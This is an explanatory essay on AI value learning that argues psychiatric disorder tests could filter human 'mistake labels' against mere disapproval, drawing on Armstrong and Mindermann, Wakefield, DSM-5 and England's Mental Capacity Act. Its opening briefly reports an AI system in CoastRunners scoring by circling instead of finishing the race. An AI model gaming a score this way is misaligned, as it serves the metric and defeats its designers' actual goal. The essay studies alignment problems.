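# Using tests of mental disorder to filter the mistake labels that teach AI systems human values

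## Why must a system that learns human values be told which choices are mistakes?

Value learning is a branch of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people want them to. Researchers study it because programmers rarely manage to write down a goal that covers every case. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, one AI system got a high score by crashing round in circles and never finished the course. A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person values from behaviour, statements or other people's judgements, so nobody has to write the goal by hand. The standard technique for learning from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from what someone does to the goals that would explain it.

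Inferring people's values from their behaviour requires an assumption about how good they are at getting what they want. Take a man who drinks every evening and tells his wife on many mornings that he means to stop. If he chooses well, he values the drink more than whatever he loses by drinking. If he chooses badly, he may care more about his health and his marriage but give in to a craving. The two explanations call for opposite kinds of help. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that systems trained on behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. A system that made this mistake with the drinker would keep him supplied with alcohol.

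Economists faced the same ambiguity with cigarettes. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Köszegi (2001) studied smoking between the day an American state enacted a tax rise and the day it took effect. Smoking fell before the price changed, which rules out any model in which smokers think only of today. That left two models. In one, smokers weigh the future costs correctly and smoke because it is worth it to them. In the other, they also look ahead, but they discount the future in a way that makes them break their own plans. The two models' predictions were too similar for the data to separate them, yet the second supports a tax at least a dollar a pack higher, because it counts the harm that smokers do to themselves. Richer data might have separated these models, but a harder problem remains even with perfect data.

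### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, is a numerical statement of what the person values: it gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, is the person's way of turning values into action, biases included. Together they produce the policy, π, which is the full rule of what the person does in each situation:

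p(R) = π

The learner must infer R from the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume, in the learner's favor, that it knows π completely, including what the drinker would do if beer cost three times as much or if a doctor frightened him. π also includes his morning remarks, since speaking is an action. Watching him for longer would add nothing, because the learner can already predict everything he does. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, and the learner must choose among the compatible pairs.

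Too many combinations of planner and reward function explain the same behaviour. For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p exists such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. A drinker could therefore value sobriety, money, or the number of red cars in his street above everything else, and some planner would lead from that value to exactly what he does. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π will produce it from some reward function. A learner that assumes the wrong planner can therefore find a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly, with no sign that the assumption was wrong.

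Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every number in R is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Some goals lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another, and researchers can tell these goals apart by watching the person in more environments. That doesn't work here, because π already covers every situation.

How much could a wrong choice cost? The measure is the value shortfall, the gap between the value a policy achieves and the best achievable, by a given R. (The technical literature calls it "regret", though it has nothing to do with feeling sorry.) In symbols, from a situation s,

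shortfall(π, R)(s) = V\*<sub>R</sub>(s) − V<sup>π</sup><sub>R</sub>(s),

where V\* is the value of the best policy and V<sup>π</sup> that of the policy in question. The same formula applies to a machine acting on the drinker's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for a neighbouring problem: whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half of the worst possible. A short calculation gives the reason. Take any R and its negative, −R. The machine's shortfall by R and its shortfall by −R always add up to the whole distance between the best and the worst that any policy could achieve by R, so at least one of them is half that distance or more. And the evidence excludes neither R nor −R.

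### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

In every science, more than one theory fits the data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test this rule with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated a thing is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They begin with three compatible pairs that no sensible person would accept.

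| Pair | What the drinker values | How he pursues it | His mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: (p<sub>π</sub>, 0) | Nothing; every action scores 0 | He does what he does, whatever he values | None |
| Greedy: (p<sub>g</sub>, R<sub>π</sub>) | Doing exactly what he does: that action scores 1, any other 0 | He takes the action with the highest immediate score | None |
| Anti-greedy: (−p<sub>g</sub>, −R<sub>π</sub>) | Doing anything else: his actual action scores −1, any other 0 | He takes the action with the lowest immediate score | Every choice he makes |

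These pairs are absurd, but they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. In any compatible pair, applying p to R yields π, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π alone. Each pair in the table needs only π plus a few lines of code, such as "ignore the reward" or "score 1 for whatever π does". All three are therefore close to the minimum length, and a learner that looks for short explanations will find them early.

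One could ban those three by hand. A pair with its signs reversed is harder to get rid of. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), that is, a planner that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite one. Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

If a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do −p and −R, and the minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. On one account, the drinker values his health and his marriage, and he acts on those values tolerably well for most of the day but fails to in the evening. On the other, he wants to ruin both but plans so perversely that he mostly protects them, and the evening drink is the one time he gets what he wants. Both accounts predict all of his behaviour. A strict count of bits might still favour one slightly, but so small a difference depends on the programming language used.

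A weaker part of the case against simplicity is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the pair people would call reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a reasonable pair must specify the size of every bias in every situation. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That seems right, but it doesn't quite establish the conclusion, because human behaviour may have no short description, and a very complex pair could still be the shortest way to produce a very complex policy. The sign reversal doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to leave the learner unsure whether to help the drinker stop or help him drink. Counting a program's running time along with its length doesn't help either, because the absurd pairs still score low on the combined measure,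 given a suitable way of feeding rewards to planners.

### What has to come from outside the behaviour

When several planner-reward pairs predict the same behaviour, the system needs an assumption that favours one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and no observation of what the person does can confirm or refute it. They compare the situation to David Hume's point that no description of what is the case yields a conclusion about what ought to be without an added premise.

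Working systems contain such assumptions already, mostly without the name. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the commonest one, Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of a choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]).

Here E[U(c)] is the expected value of the choice to the person, and β ranges from zero, for someone who chooses at random, towards infinity, for someone who never errs. The model treats mistakes as random noise. The drinker makes the same mistake at the same hour every evening, so the model treats it as a preference.

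A learner that allows for more kinds of error infers preferences better. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a learner that allows for false beliefs and temptation, and gave it the choices of a simulated person who ate at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A version that did not allow for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. In a similar case, 120 volunteers also rated "tempted by the doughnut" as the best explanation. This agreement is encouraging, but the learner could infer temptation only because the researchers had included it among the possible errors.

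Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, show how one modest assumption can let us identify a person's mistake from her bets. A woman bets on tails after three heads in a row and on heads after three tails, and accepts lower stakes to do so. If we assume she cares about money and not about which side of the coin she bets on, she must believe that the other side is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy. Once we know about that mistake, we can infer her preferences from her other bets. After three heads she prefers a gamble that pays four oranges on tails to one that pays five apples on tails, so she likes oranges better. But someone could insist that she makes no mistake and just enjoys betting on tails after heads. Kőszegi and Rabin rightly consider this worse economics, but her bets alone do not refute it.

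Experiments are a natural next step. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who plays several slot machines while an observer sees only which machine he picks. If he overlooks half of his wins on machines that pay out 80% and 40% of the time, he behaves exactly like an attentive user with the same starting beliefs whose machines pay out 40% and 20% of the time. No amount of watching can distinguish the two users. Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. An observer can expose it by making his favourite machine fail many times in a row, since an unbiased user would give up on the machine and a biased one would stay. This test relies on the model's assumption that the user wants payouts and learns in a standard way. But what the drinker wants is in question, and his full policy already includes his response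 to any experiment.

Another approach is to supply the values directly for some cases. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept the 2017 result as a limit on learning from behaviour alone and train their system on behaviour paired with known rewards. The system does well on simulated robot tasks, where the experimenters know the reward because they chose it, but nobody has known rewards to train on for a person's marriage or drinking habit.

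One might also infer what a person wants by examining how they make decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. Her decision procedure would show which, since it could call either when her cards make a win likely or when Bob's manner makes a loss likely. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and the variables in a brain do not have names.

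### Mistake labels

People routinely judge that others are making mistakes. They say that a friend drinks against his own interests, for example, and other friends agree. Yet the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that did not come from observation. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, traces these assumptions to an evolved capacity for empathy, which makes one interpretation of other people seem like fact. A machine that lacks this capacity could treat humans as fully rational without contradicting anything it had seen.

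Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that designers use this agreement. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a practical way to do this, in which people label some examples of bias and the system generalises from them. A mistake label is a recorded human judgement that a given choice was irrational, pathological or an error. The judge may be a friend, a doctor or the drinker himself the next morning. The label applies to that particular choice, not to every choice made in the same kind of situation. This distinction also matters when people rate a chatbot's answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises methods that discount every response in a situation prone to bias, because they also throw out the responses that avoided the bias.

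Armstrong and Mindermann do not work through this case, but the definitions imply that a few labels can rule out several wrong pairs. Labelling Tuesday's drink a mistake rules out the indifferent and greedy pairs, under which the drinker never errs. Labelling breakfast a sensible choice rules out the anti-greedy pair. The sign-reversed pair gets both judgements backwards, so either label rules it out. Many other odd pairs will agree with both labels and be wrong about other choices, so a learner would need many labels and some way to generalise from them. A designer must also decide to treat the labels as true. That decision is the normative assumption, and without it a label is only another piece of behaviour, this time the judge's.

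Some judges call a choice a mistake because they dislike it. Doctors once diagnosed homosexuality as an illness, and one classified slaves' flight from their owners as a disease. A value learner that trusted these diagnoses would have concluded that a slave who ran away valued his captivity and ran by mistake. A disapproval label is a mistake label that the judge would not have given if she had not disapproved of the conduct. A doctor who detests drinking may still have called Tuesday's drink a mistake for reasons that would have moved her anyway, in which case her label is not a disapproval label. Disagreement between judges is not always a sign of disapproval either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. They conclude that a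 verdict on someone's rationality carries information about the culture and history of whoever gives it, and this applies to disapproval labels too.

The proposed remedy is to check the labels before the learner uses them. Psychiatrists have argued for decades over how to tell genuine disorder from difference that other people dislike. A disorder test is a stated criterion for telling them apart, and the best known, Jerome Wakefield's, requires both a dysfunction and harm to the person. Used as a filter, such a test would keep, discard or down-weight each mistake label depending on whether the labelled choice came from a disorder as the test defines it. The filter might keep the drinker's label if his drinking comes from a dysfunction that harms him, but it should not keep the runaway's. Almost nobody has written about using psychiatry's tests in value learning this way, and an obvious weakness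 is that the test may need normative assumptions of its own.

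## Which disorder tests are meant to set disapproval aside, and do they sort known cases correctly?

A filter on mistake labels could use Wakefield's harmful dysfunction analysis, the definition of mental disorder in American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, or a rule in English law about people who make unwise decisions. All three give sensible answers about the notorious historical diagnoses when applied with present knowledge, but the doctors who made those diagnoses had different beliefs about the facts.

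### What each test requires

Jerome Wakefield, a professor of social work at New York University, argued in 1992 that a disorder must meet two conditions. It must result from "the inability of some internal mechanism to perform its natural function" (quoted in Fagerberg, 2023, *Medical Disorder Is Not a Black Box Essentialist Concept*), and it must harm the person, or deprive them of some benefit, by the standards of their culture. A mechanism's natural function is an effect that helps explain, through evolution, why the mechanism exists and has the structure it has. Eyes exist because seeing helped our ancestors, so an eye that cannot see has a dysfunction.

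Wakefield intends the dysfunction condition to be factual, so that it holds or fails whatever anyone thinks of the person. On this he agrees with the philosopher Christopher Boorse, who thinks dysfunction alone is enough for disorder. Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, quotes Boorse's view that requiring a biological dysfunction helps prevent the political abuse of medical vocabulary. The harm condition is a value judgement, and Wakefield includes it because some dysfunctions harm nobody. In 1788 the Scottish pathologist Matthew Baillie described a corpse whose heart, liver and other organs lay in mirror image. Baillie thought the body had departed from nature's plan but that the man's health could not have suffered, and doctors today rarely call the condition a disease.

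The harm need not outweigh every benefit: cowpox is a disorder even though it protects against smallpox. In a 2020 paper with Conrad, Wakefield seems to have loosened the harm requirement further. The philosopher Neil Feit, commenting in the University at Buffalo's *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder* (2020), points out that mild harm now appears to suffice, and that a condition need only be of a type that typically does harm. Another commenter, Stephen Kershnar, objected that this requirement is very easy to meet if a culture's own standards decide what harm is. His objection implies that a filter would have to rely mostly on the dysfunction requirement to keep disapproval out.

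The second test comes from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* quotes the definition in the fifth edition, DSM-5 (2013). Under this definition, a mental disorder is a syndrome with a clinically significant disturbance in a person's thinking, emotion regulation or behaviour that reflects a dysfunction in the underlying psychological, biological or developmental processes. Distress or disability "usually" accompanies a disorder, so the definition does not require harm. It excludes expectable or culturally approved responses to a common stressor or loss, such as grief after a death. It also excludes political, religious or sexual deviance, and conflicts mainly between a person and society, "unless the deviance or conflict results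 from a dysfunction in the individual".

This last exclusion protects people less than it seems to. The definition already requires every disorder to involve a dysfunction, so deviance without one was never a disorder. The clause is a reminder for the cases where doctors are most likely to forget this, but it doesn't bar a doctor from using the deviance itself as evidence of dysfunction. The Mental Health Act 2015 of the Australian Capital Territory comes closer to doing so. In the wording that *Mental health acts and out-of-hospital care* reproduces, nobody counts as mentally ill "only because" of a political opinion, a religious belief, a philosophy or a sexual orientation. A doctor whose only evidence is the patient's opinions therefore can't find the patient mentally ill under the Act, whereas under the DSM she may still assert that the opinions come from a dysfunction.

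*Definitions of "Mental Disorder" from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025) compares the six definitions that the manual printed between 1980 and 2022. All six separate deviance from disorder and refer to dysfunction. The 1980 edition, DSM-III, called the existence of a dysfunction "an inference", and later editions dropped that caution without defining the word "dysfunction". Troisi, a critic cited in the paper, calls the result a tautology, since the disorder is a sign of the dysfunction and the dysfunction is what makes it a disorder. According to Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026), the diagnostic criteria rely on an everyday notion that something is "not doing what it is supposed to do" by ordinary norms of what is expected and typical. Those norms let disapproval influence the judgment, so that where wives are supposed to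 obey, a disobedient wife is judged to have something wrong with her.

The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) announces proposals to redesign the manual to record biological measures and social circumstances alongside the diagnosis. Psychiatry at the Margins urges the Association either to state what it means by dysfunction or to remove the word from the definition. Removing it would be more honest than leaving it vague, but the definition excludes social deviance unless it results from a dysfunction, so that exception would need a new condition.

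The English test serves another purpose. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005) governs when other people may decide for someone, so it tests capacity and does not test for disorder. Everyone has capacity until someone shows otherwise, on the balance of probabilities. To lack it, a person must be unable to make a particular decision at the time, and the inability must come from an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain. A person is unable to decide if he cannot do at least one of four things:

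- understand the information relevant to the decision;
- retain it, if only for a short period;
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision;
- communicate the decision by any means.

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding. Before treating a person as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them, such as by explaining things in simple language. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision".

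Under the Act, assessors judge capacity by how a person handles the facts about the choice in front of him. A finding of incapacity requires neither harm nor a theory of what minds evolved to do. It also covers one decision at a time, as a mistake label does, whereas a diagnosis covers a person for months or years. The word "merely" is a weakness, because it stops an unwise decision from settling the question alone but still lets an assessor count it alongside other evidence.

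### How the tests sort the cases

In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, claimed that slaves ran away because of a disease he named drapetomania. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in the DSM until its trustees voted to remove it in December 1973. From the 1960s to the 1980s Soviet psychiatrists sent dissidents to hospital, often with a diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia", whose supposed signs included "reformist delusions". The table also includes anorexia, a religious fast, and a shopper who pays more for a bottle of wine after seeing an irrelevant high number.

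Each historical case has two rows, one that accepts what the diagnosing doctors believed and one that uses present evidence. For the Mental Capacity Act, the decision in question is the one the judge disliked: to run, to have a same-sex partner, to protest, or not to eat.

| Case | Harmful dysfunction | DSM-5 definition | Mental Capacity Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight from slavery, on Cartwright's beliefs | Disorder | Disorder | Has capacity (disputed) |
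| Flight from slavery, on present evidence | No disorder | No disorder | Has capacity |
| Homosexuality, on the prevailing psychiatric view before 1973 | Disorder | Disorder | Has capacity |
| Homosexuality, on present evidence and values | No disorder (reason disputed) | No disorder (reason disputed) | Has capacity |
| Soviet dissent, on the diagnosing doctors' findings | Disorder | Disorder | Lacks capacity (disputed) |
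| Soviet dissent, on present evidence | No disorder | No disorder | Has capacity |
| Anorexia | Disorder | Disorder | Depends on the patient and the decision (disputed) |
| Religious fast | No disorder (disputed at the extreme) | No disorder (disputed at the extreme) | Has capacity |
| Paying more because of an irrelevant number | No disorder | No disorder | Has capacity |

Homosexuality is the hardest case for using the factual half of Wakefield's test to keep disapproval out. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who led the argument for removing it from the list of mental disorders, never settled whether a dysfunction causes it. In Wakefield's reconstruction, Spitzer argued from harm. In a crowded world where heterosexuals commonly used birth control, people had come to value sex and love more for mutual satisfaction and less for reproduction. By that standard, the only harm to gay people came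 from social oppression. Spitzer wrote that the issue was "a value judgment about heterosexuality, rather than a factual dispute about homosexuality".

So Wakefield's test gives the modern answer here because values changed. A judge in 1950 would have found harm if he and his culture thought that a life without a spouse and children was a deprivation. Boorse also pointed out that Spitzer counted the pain of social disapproval and illegality as harm for other unusual sexual interests but ignored it for homosexuality. Wakefield concedes the inconsistency but thinks the main argument survives it, and praises Spitzer for avoiding a factual question that nobody could answer. Avoiding that question was a good way to end a dispute within a profession, but it is less reassuring in a filter, which would depend on the same value judgement to discard the label.

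DSM-5 makes Spitzer's approach harder to use. *Mental Disorder* describes how the 1980 definition put distress and disability first, partly to justify removing homosexuality, and how DSM-5 put dysfunction first instead. If disorders usually but not always involve harm, showing that homosexuality is harmless no longer proves that it isn't a disorder. Someone who holds that it isn't must either deny that it involves a dysfunction or argue that a harmless difference is not a "clinically significant" disturbance. The second argument seems right to me in substance, but it makes harm a requirement again through the phrase "clinically significant".

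*What is a mental disorder?* had proposed a definition for DSM-5 that required distress or disability, which would have preserved Spitzer's argument.

Requiring distress also has a drawback, because disapproval causes distress. When the trustees removed homosexuality in 1973, they replaced it with a diagnosis for people who were disturbed by their orientation or wished to change it. The tenth edition of the World Health Organization's manual, the ICD, also kept categories related to sexual orientation. The working group that proposed deleting them had to use a definition that mentions distress and interference with personal functions but not dysfunction. Its paper, *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation*, notes that such a broad definition might include ordinary grief. The definition could equally include a gay man who is distressed only because his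 neighbours disapprove of him.

Anorexia passes the first two tests more easily. Patients go on restricting food at a dangerous weight, and many still feel fat. Their control of eating or perception of their body has plausibly failed, though nobody has shown exactly how, and the illness can kill. Capacity is harder to judge. A patient may know more about starvation than her doctor does, so the question is whether she can use or weigh what she knows. In 2012 a judge in England's Court of Protection found that one woman with severe anorexia could not, because her fear of gaining weight overrode everything else. She might still have been able to decide where to live. The danger is that an assessor will infer from a patient's refusal to eat that she can't weigh what she knows, and so treat an unwise decision as proof of incapacity after all.

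Most people who fast for religious reasons eat again when the fast ends, and they can explain both the risks and their reasons. Catherine of Siena, who died in 1380 after years of eating very little, is a less clear case, and historians disagree about whether to call her anorexic. Her letters are better evidence than her piety or her weight because they help show whether she was unable to eat or chose not to. She wrote that she forced herself to try to eat and prayed to be able to eat like other people.

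The shopper is healthy and has capacity, so every test correctly classifies him as having no disorder. He has still made a mistake, and would probably agree if he learned what had swayed him. Irrelevant numbers influence nearly everyone, even when no mechanism has failed. A filter that kept only the mistake labels that pass a disorder test would discard his, although nobody applied it out of disapproval.

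### Would the tests have caught the errors at the time?

Cartwright went beyond expressing dislike of runaway slaves and claimed that they had a dysfunction. In his account, God had made Black people to submit, and a slave who ran away had lost that natural disposition because his owner had treated him either too much as an equal or too cruelly. He also thought slaves were better off in submission, so in his view losing the disposition harmed them. He prescribed treating slaves like children and whipping those who seemed discontented.

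Fagerberg shows that Wakefield's conditions don't require knowledge of natural selection, so Cartwright could have met them even though he wrote eight years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Wakefield claims that people apply the concept of disorder when they believe something has gone wrong inside a person and that this is bad. He brings in evolution only afterwards, as a scientific theory of what functions are. People can therefore share the concept but apply it differently because their factual beliefs differ, just as two people can agree on what "bachelor" means but disagree about whether a certain man is one. Cartwright had the concept but applied it on the basis of false beliefs.

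Wakefield's analysis is therefore better at explaining corrections than at producing them. He predicts that people will tend to stop calling a supposed disorder a disorder when they learn that it involves no dysfunction, but someone has to discover that first. The DSM clause has the same limitation, since Cartwright would have said that the slave's conflict with society resulted from a dysfunction in the slave.

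No observation could have refuted Cartwright's claim about God's purpose, but some evidence against his claim that running away was a disease was already in print by 1851. Frederick Douglass escaped from Maryland in 1838, settled in Massachusetts, and in 1845 published a book that explained why he had run. If a disease had driven him, he should have kept running after he was free, or at least been unable to give reasons that would move anyone else. White men held captive by pirates or enemy armies also tried to escape, and doctors did not look for a disease in them. To make a sound comparison, Cartwright needed to check how people without the supposed defect behave in the same situation.

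DSM-5 excludes expectable responses to common stressors, and that provision fits this evidence better than its clause on deviance does, because flight is an expectable response to slavery. Cartwright would have denied that slavery was a stressor, but anyone could challenge that denial by asking the slaves, and the Mental Capacity Act would have required asking them. A man who plans his route, hides by day and knows what will happen if his pursuers catch him can understand and weigh the consequences of running, so the table lists him as having capacity even on Cartwright's beliefs. The cell is disputed because a slaveholder could insist that the man had failed to weigh the benefits of bondage, and because Louisiana law gave the man no right to decide. Even a careful test of capacity is of little use to someone whom the assessors don't regard as entitled to choose.

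The evidence on homosexuality came closer to a proper experiment. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a comparison of 30 gay men with 30 heterosexual men of similar age, intelligence and education. None were psychiatric patients, whereas many psychiatrists had formed their views from patients, who had come to them because they were unhappy. Hooker gave the men standard personality tests and asked experts to judge the results without knowing which men were gay. The experts rated the two groups as equally well adjusted and could not reliably pick out the gay men. This refuted the claim that homosexuality always comes with wider mental disturbance, but not the narrower claim, which Spitzer left open, that a mechanism for sexual attraction had failed. The Association's members upheld the trustees' decision in a 1974 ballot, with 58 per cent in favour. The vote could settle what the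 profession was prepared to call harm, but not whether a mechanism had failed.

Soviet psychiatrists backed their diagnoses of dissidents with a theory that schizophrenia could develop so slowly that the patient seemed normal to everyone but a specialist. This made the diagnosis almost impossible to refute, because the absence of ordinary symptoms was consistent with the disease. *What is a mental disorder?* notes that DSM-III warned clinicians against labelling political deviance as disease, but a doctor who sincerely believed the theory would have thought the warning did not apply to her patient. On capacity, she might have said that a man with reformist delusions cannot weigh the consequences of protest. The table marks that cell as disputed because many dissidents openly weighed the risk of prison and protested anyway.

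Independent examination exposed the error in one well-known case. In 1969, psychiatrists in Tashkent examined Pyotr Grigorenko, a general turned dissident, and found him sane. Later that year, the Serbsky Institute in Moscow overruled them and diagnosed a paranoid illness. American psychiatrists examined him after he had left the country and found no mental illness. The Tashkent finding was available at the time of the Serbsky diagnosis, and a rule that took the disagreement seriously would have stopped that diagnosis. But no definition of disorder can stop a doctor from lying, and a value learner given only the Serbsky label could not have detected that another commission had disagreed.

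In each of these cases, the main evidence of dysfunction was the conduct that people disliked. A stricter test would require other evidence, such as failures where nobody disapproves, the person's failed attempts to act differently, or agreement among examiners who do not know about the conduct. None of the three tests fully includes this requirement. The Mental Capacity Act comes closest, because assessors must look at how the person understands and weighs information, and may not rely merely on behaviour that invites "unjustified assumptions" about capacity.

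The requirement cannot be absolute, because Baillie correctly inferred from a corpse's reversed organs alone that the body departed from nature's plan. Much later, researchers traced the reversal to tiny hairs on the cells of the early embryo, whose motion sets the body's left and right. Baillie's inference was safe because nothing in the man's circumstances could explain a heart on the wrong side, whereas slavery explains why enslaved people ran away.

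A strict filter would also discard many genuine labels. Bergner and Bunford, whose objection Vacca and colleagues report, argue that a doctor who applied the DSM-5 definition rigorously could hardly diagnose anyone, because she would first have to establish the dysfunction. Psychiatry at the Margins reports that the committee redesigning the DSM found no biological marker accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis, with the recent exception of Alzheimer's disease. Requiring laboratory proof would have stopped Cartwright, but it would also throw out nearly every label that a good psychiatrist gives today. For most labels, the best evidence a filter could get is more modest, like that of the patient who tries to eat and fails.

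## How would a disorder test work as a filter on mistake labels?

Evidence such as a patient's failed attempts to eat makes a disorder more likely without proving it, so a filter has to work with probabilities. For each mistake label, a tester estimates q, the probability that the labelled choice came from a dysfunction and harmed the person who made it. The tester could be a clinician, but a value learner might need millions of labels, so a language model is more likely. The rule is then

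keep the label if q > t; otherwise discard it,

where t is a threshold that the designer sets. Estimating dysfunction and harm is a hard problem in itself, but even a tester who did it well could leave the learner with worse labels than before. Nobody seems to have built such a filter. This rule is the plainest way to turn the proposal into a procedure, and the numbers in the examples are hypothetical unless they come from a named source.

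### What a kept label changes

A value learner gives each planner-reward pair a weight, which is the probability that the pair correctly describes the person. If two pairs predict the same behaviour, watching the drinker cannot shift weight between them, but a mistake label can, provided that each pair implies whether the choice was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that this can be worked out for a single decision by comparing the person's policy with one that differs only in making the best choice there, according to the pair's reward R. If the altered policy achieves more reward, the original choice was a mistake according to that pair.

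Suppose the learner has narrowed the drinker down to two pairs and gives them equal weight. In the health pair, he values his health and gives in to a craving. In the drink pair, he values the drink and chooses well. Suppose also that judges call a choice a mistake 80% of the time when it is one and 20% of the time when it isn't. Once a judge has labelled Tuesday's drink a mistake, Bayes' rule gives

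odds of the health pair against the drink pair = 1 × 0.8/0.2 = 4.

The weight on the health pair rises from 50% to 80%. A second judge who independently reached the same verdict would raise the odds to 16 to 1. The 80% and 20% figures rest on a normative assumption, because nobody can measure how often judges are right without already knowing which choices were mistakes.

A judge who detests drinking might have given the label regardless of which pair was true. If so, her label is no evidence either way, and the correct factor is 1. If the learner multiplies by 4 anyway, ten judges like her push the odds past a million to one. The filter is meant to prevent this by discarding such labels, which leaves the odds unchanged. Discarding a label does not tell the learner that the drink was a good choice.

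### Most mistakes are not disorders

The obvious design keeps only the labels that pass the test. Its main problem is that most mistakes, like that of the shopper swayed by an irrelevant number, involve no disorder. A traveller who misreads a timetable and misses the last train has made a mistake by anyone's standards, including his own, but he has no disorder, so q is close to zero and the filter discards the label. Labels like this one need filtering least, because hardly anyone disapproves of missing a train.

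A learner that loses its labels for ordinary errors falls back on its default model of people, which may read any regular error as a preference. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) also shows that a person's errors can reveal more about what the person values than perfect rationality would, provided the learner models them correctly. For instance, someone who never errs picks the better of two cafés every time, whether it is slightly better or far better. If someone else slips more often when the cafés are close in value, a learner that knows these are slips can tell from their frequency how close the cafés are.

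The opposite problem is that people with disorders often choose well. Bortolotti (2014) writes in *Madness, rationality, and epistemic innocence* that people with a diagnosis don't all behave irrationally, and that people without one sometimes do. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 71% of psychiatric patients had the capacity to decide about their treatment. Capacity doesn't guarantee a good choice, but it makes it risky to blame the illness for whatever a patient decides. A person may also have the capacity for one decision but not another. Raffard, Bayard and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-sectional study on the dissociation of decision-making capacity for antipsychotic treatment*, assessed 27 people with schizophrenia. Of those who could not consent to antipsychotic drugs, a third could still consent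 to a COVID-19 vaccination, though the sample is too small for that fraction to be precise.

Some diagnosed groups may even choose more consistently than other people. *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions* reports that autistic participants were less likely to reverse a preference because of the other options available. *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively* suggests that the two groups differ in how they describe their reasoning, not in how well they reason. If either finding is right, a diagnosis of autism would be a poor reason to call someone's choice a mistake. So q has to describe the particular choice. A filter based on diagnosis would keep mistake labels on the good decisions of people with schizophrenia and discard them from the bad decisions of everyone else.

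### Testing fewer labels, or trusting them less

A more sensible design flags the labels about socially contested conduct, such as sex, religion, politics, drugs and eating, and tests only those. The rest go to the learner untested. The test would apply to the labels on the runaway slave and the drinker, but not to the traveller's label. Someone has to decide what counts as contested, and that decision itself involves a value judgement.

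Another design discards nothing and gives each label a weight according to how far the learner should trust it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* contains a working version for people's comparisons of chatbot answers, with cognitive bias in the place of disapproval. A language model estimates D, the probability that bias influenced the person's choice between two answers. The weight on that comparison is

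β = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−k(θ − D)</sup>),

where θ is the value of D at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With a very large k the formula becomes a keep-or-discard rule with its cut at θ. The researchers trained a model on data in which the biased answer won three comparisons out of four. With these weights the model went on to give the correct answer 67.6% of the time, against 1.8% when every comparison had the same weight.

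The effect is large, but it depended on the language model recognising the bias. The improvement was over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but at most one point for the four kinds it detected with less than 55% accuracy. The researchers also set θ and k using questions that had correct answers, and nobody has a correct answer for the drinker. They left out stereotyping because they considered it a social bias, not a cognitive one, so the experiment did not cover the kind of bias most like disapproval. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a machine overrules what people say they prefer. They reply that they do this only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally, but such experiments rarely exist for contested conduct.

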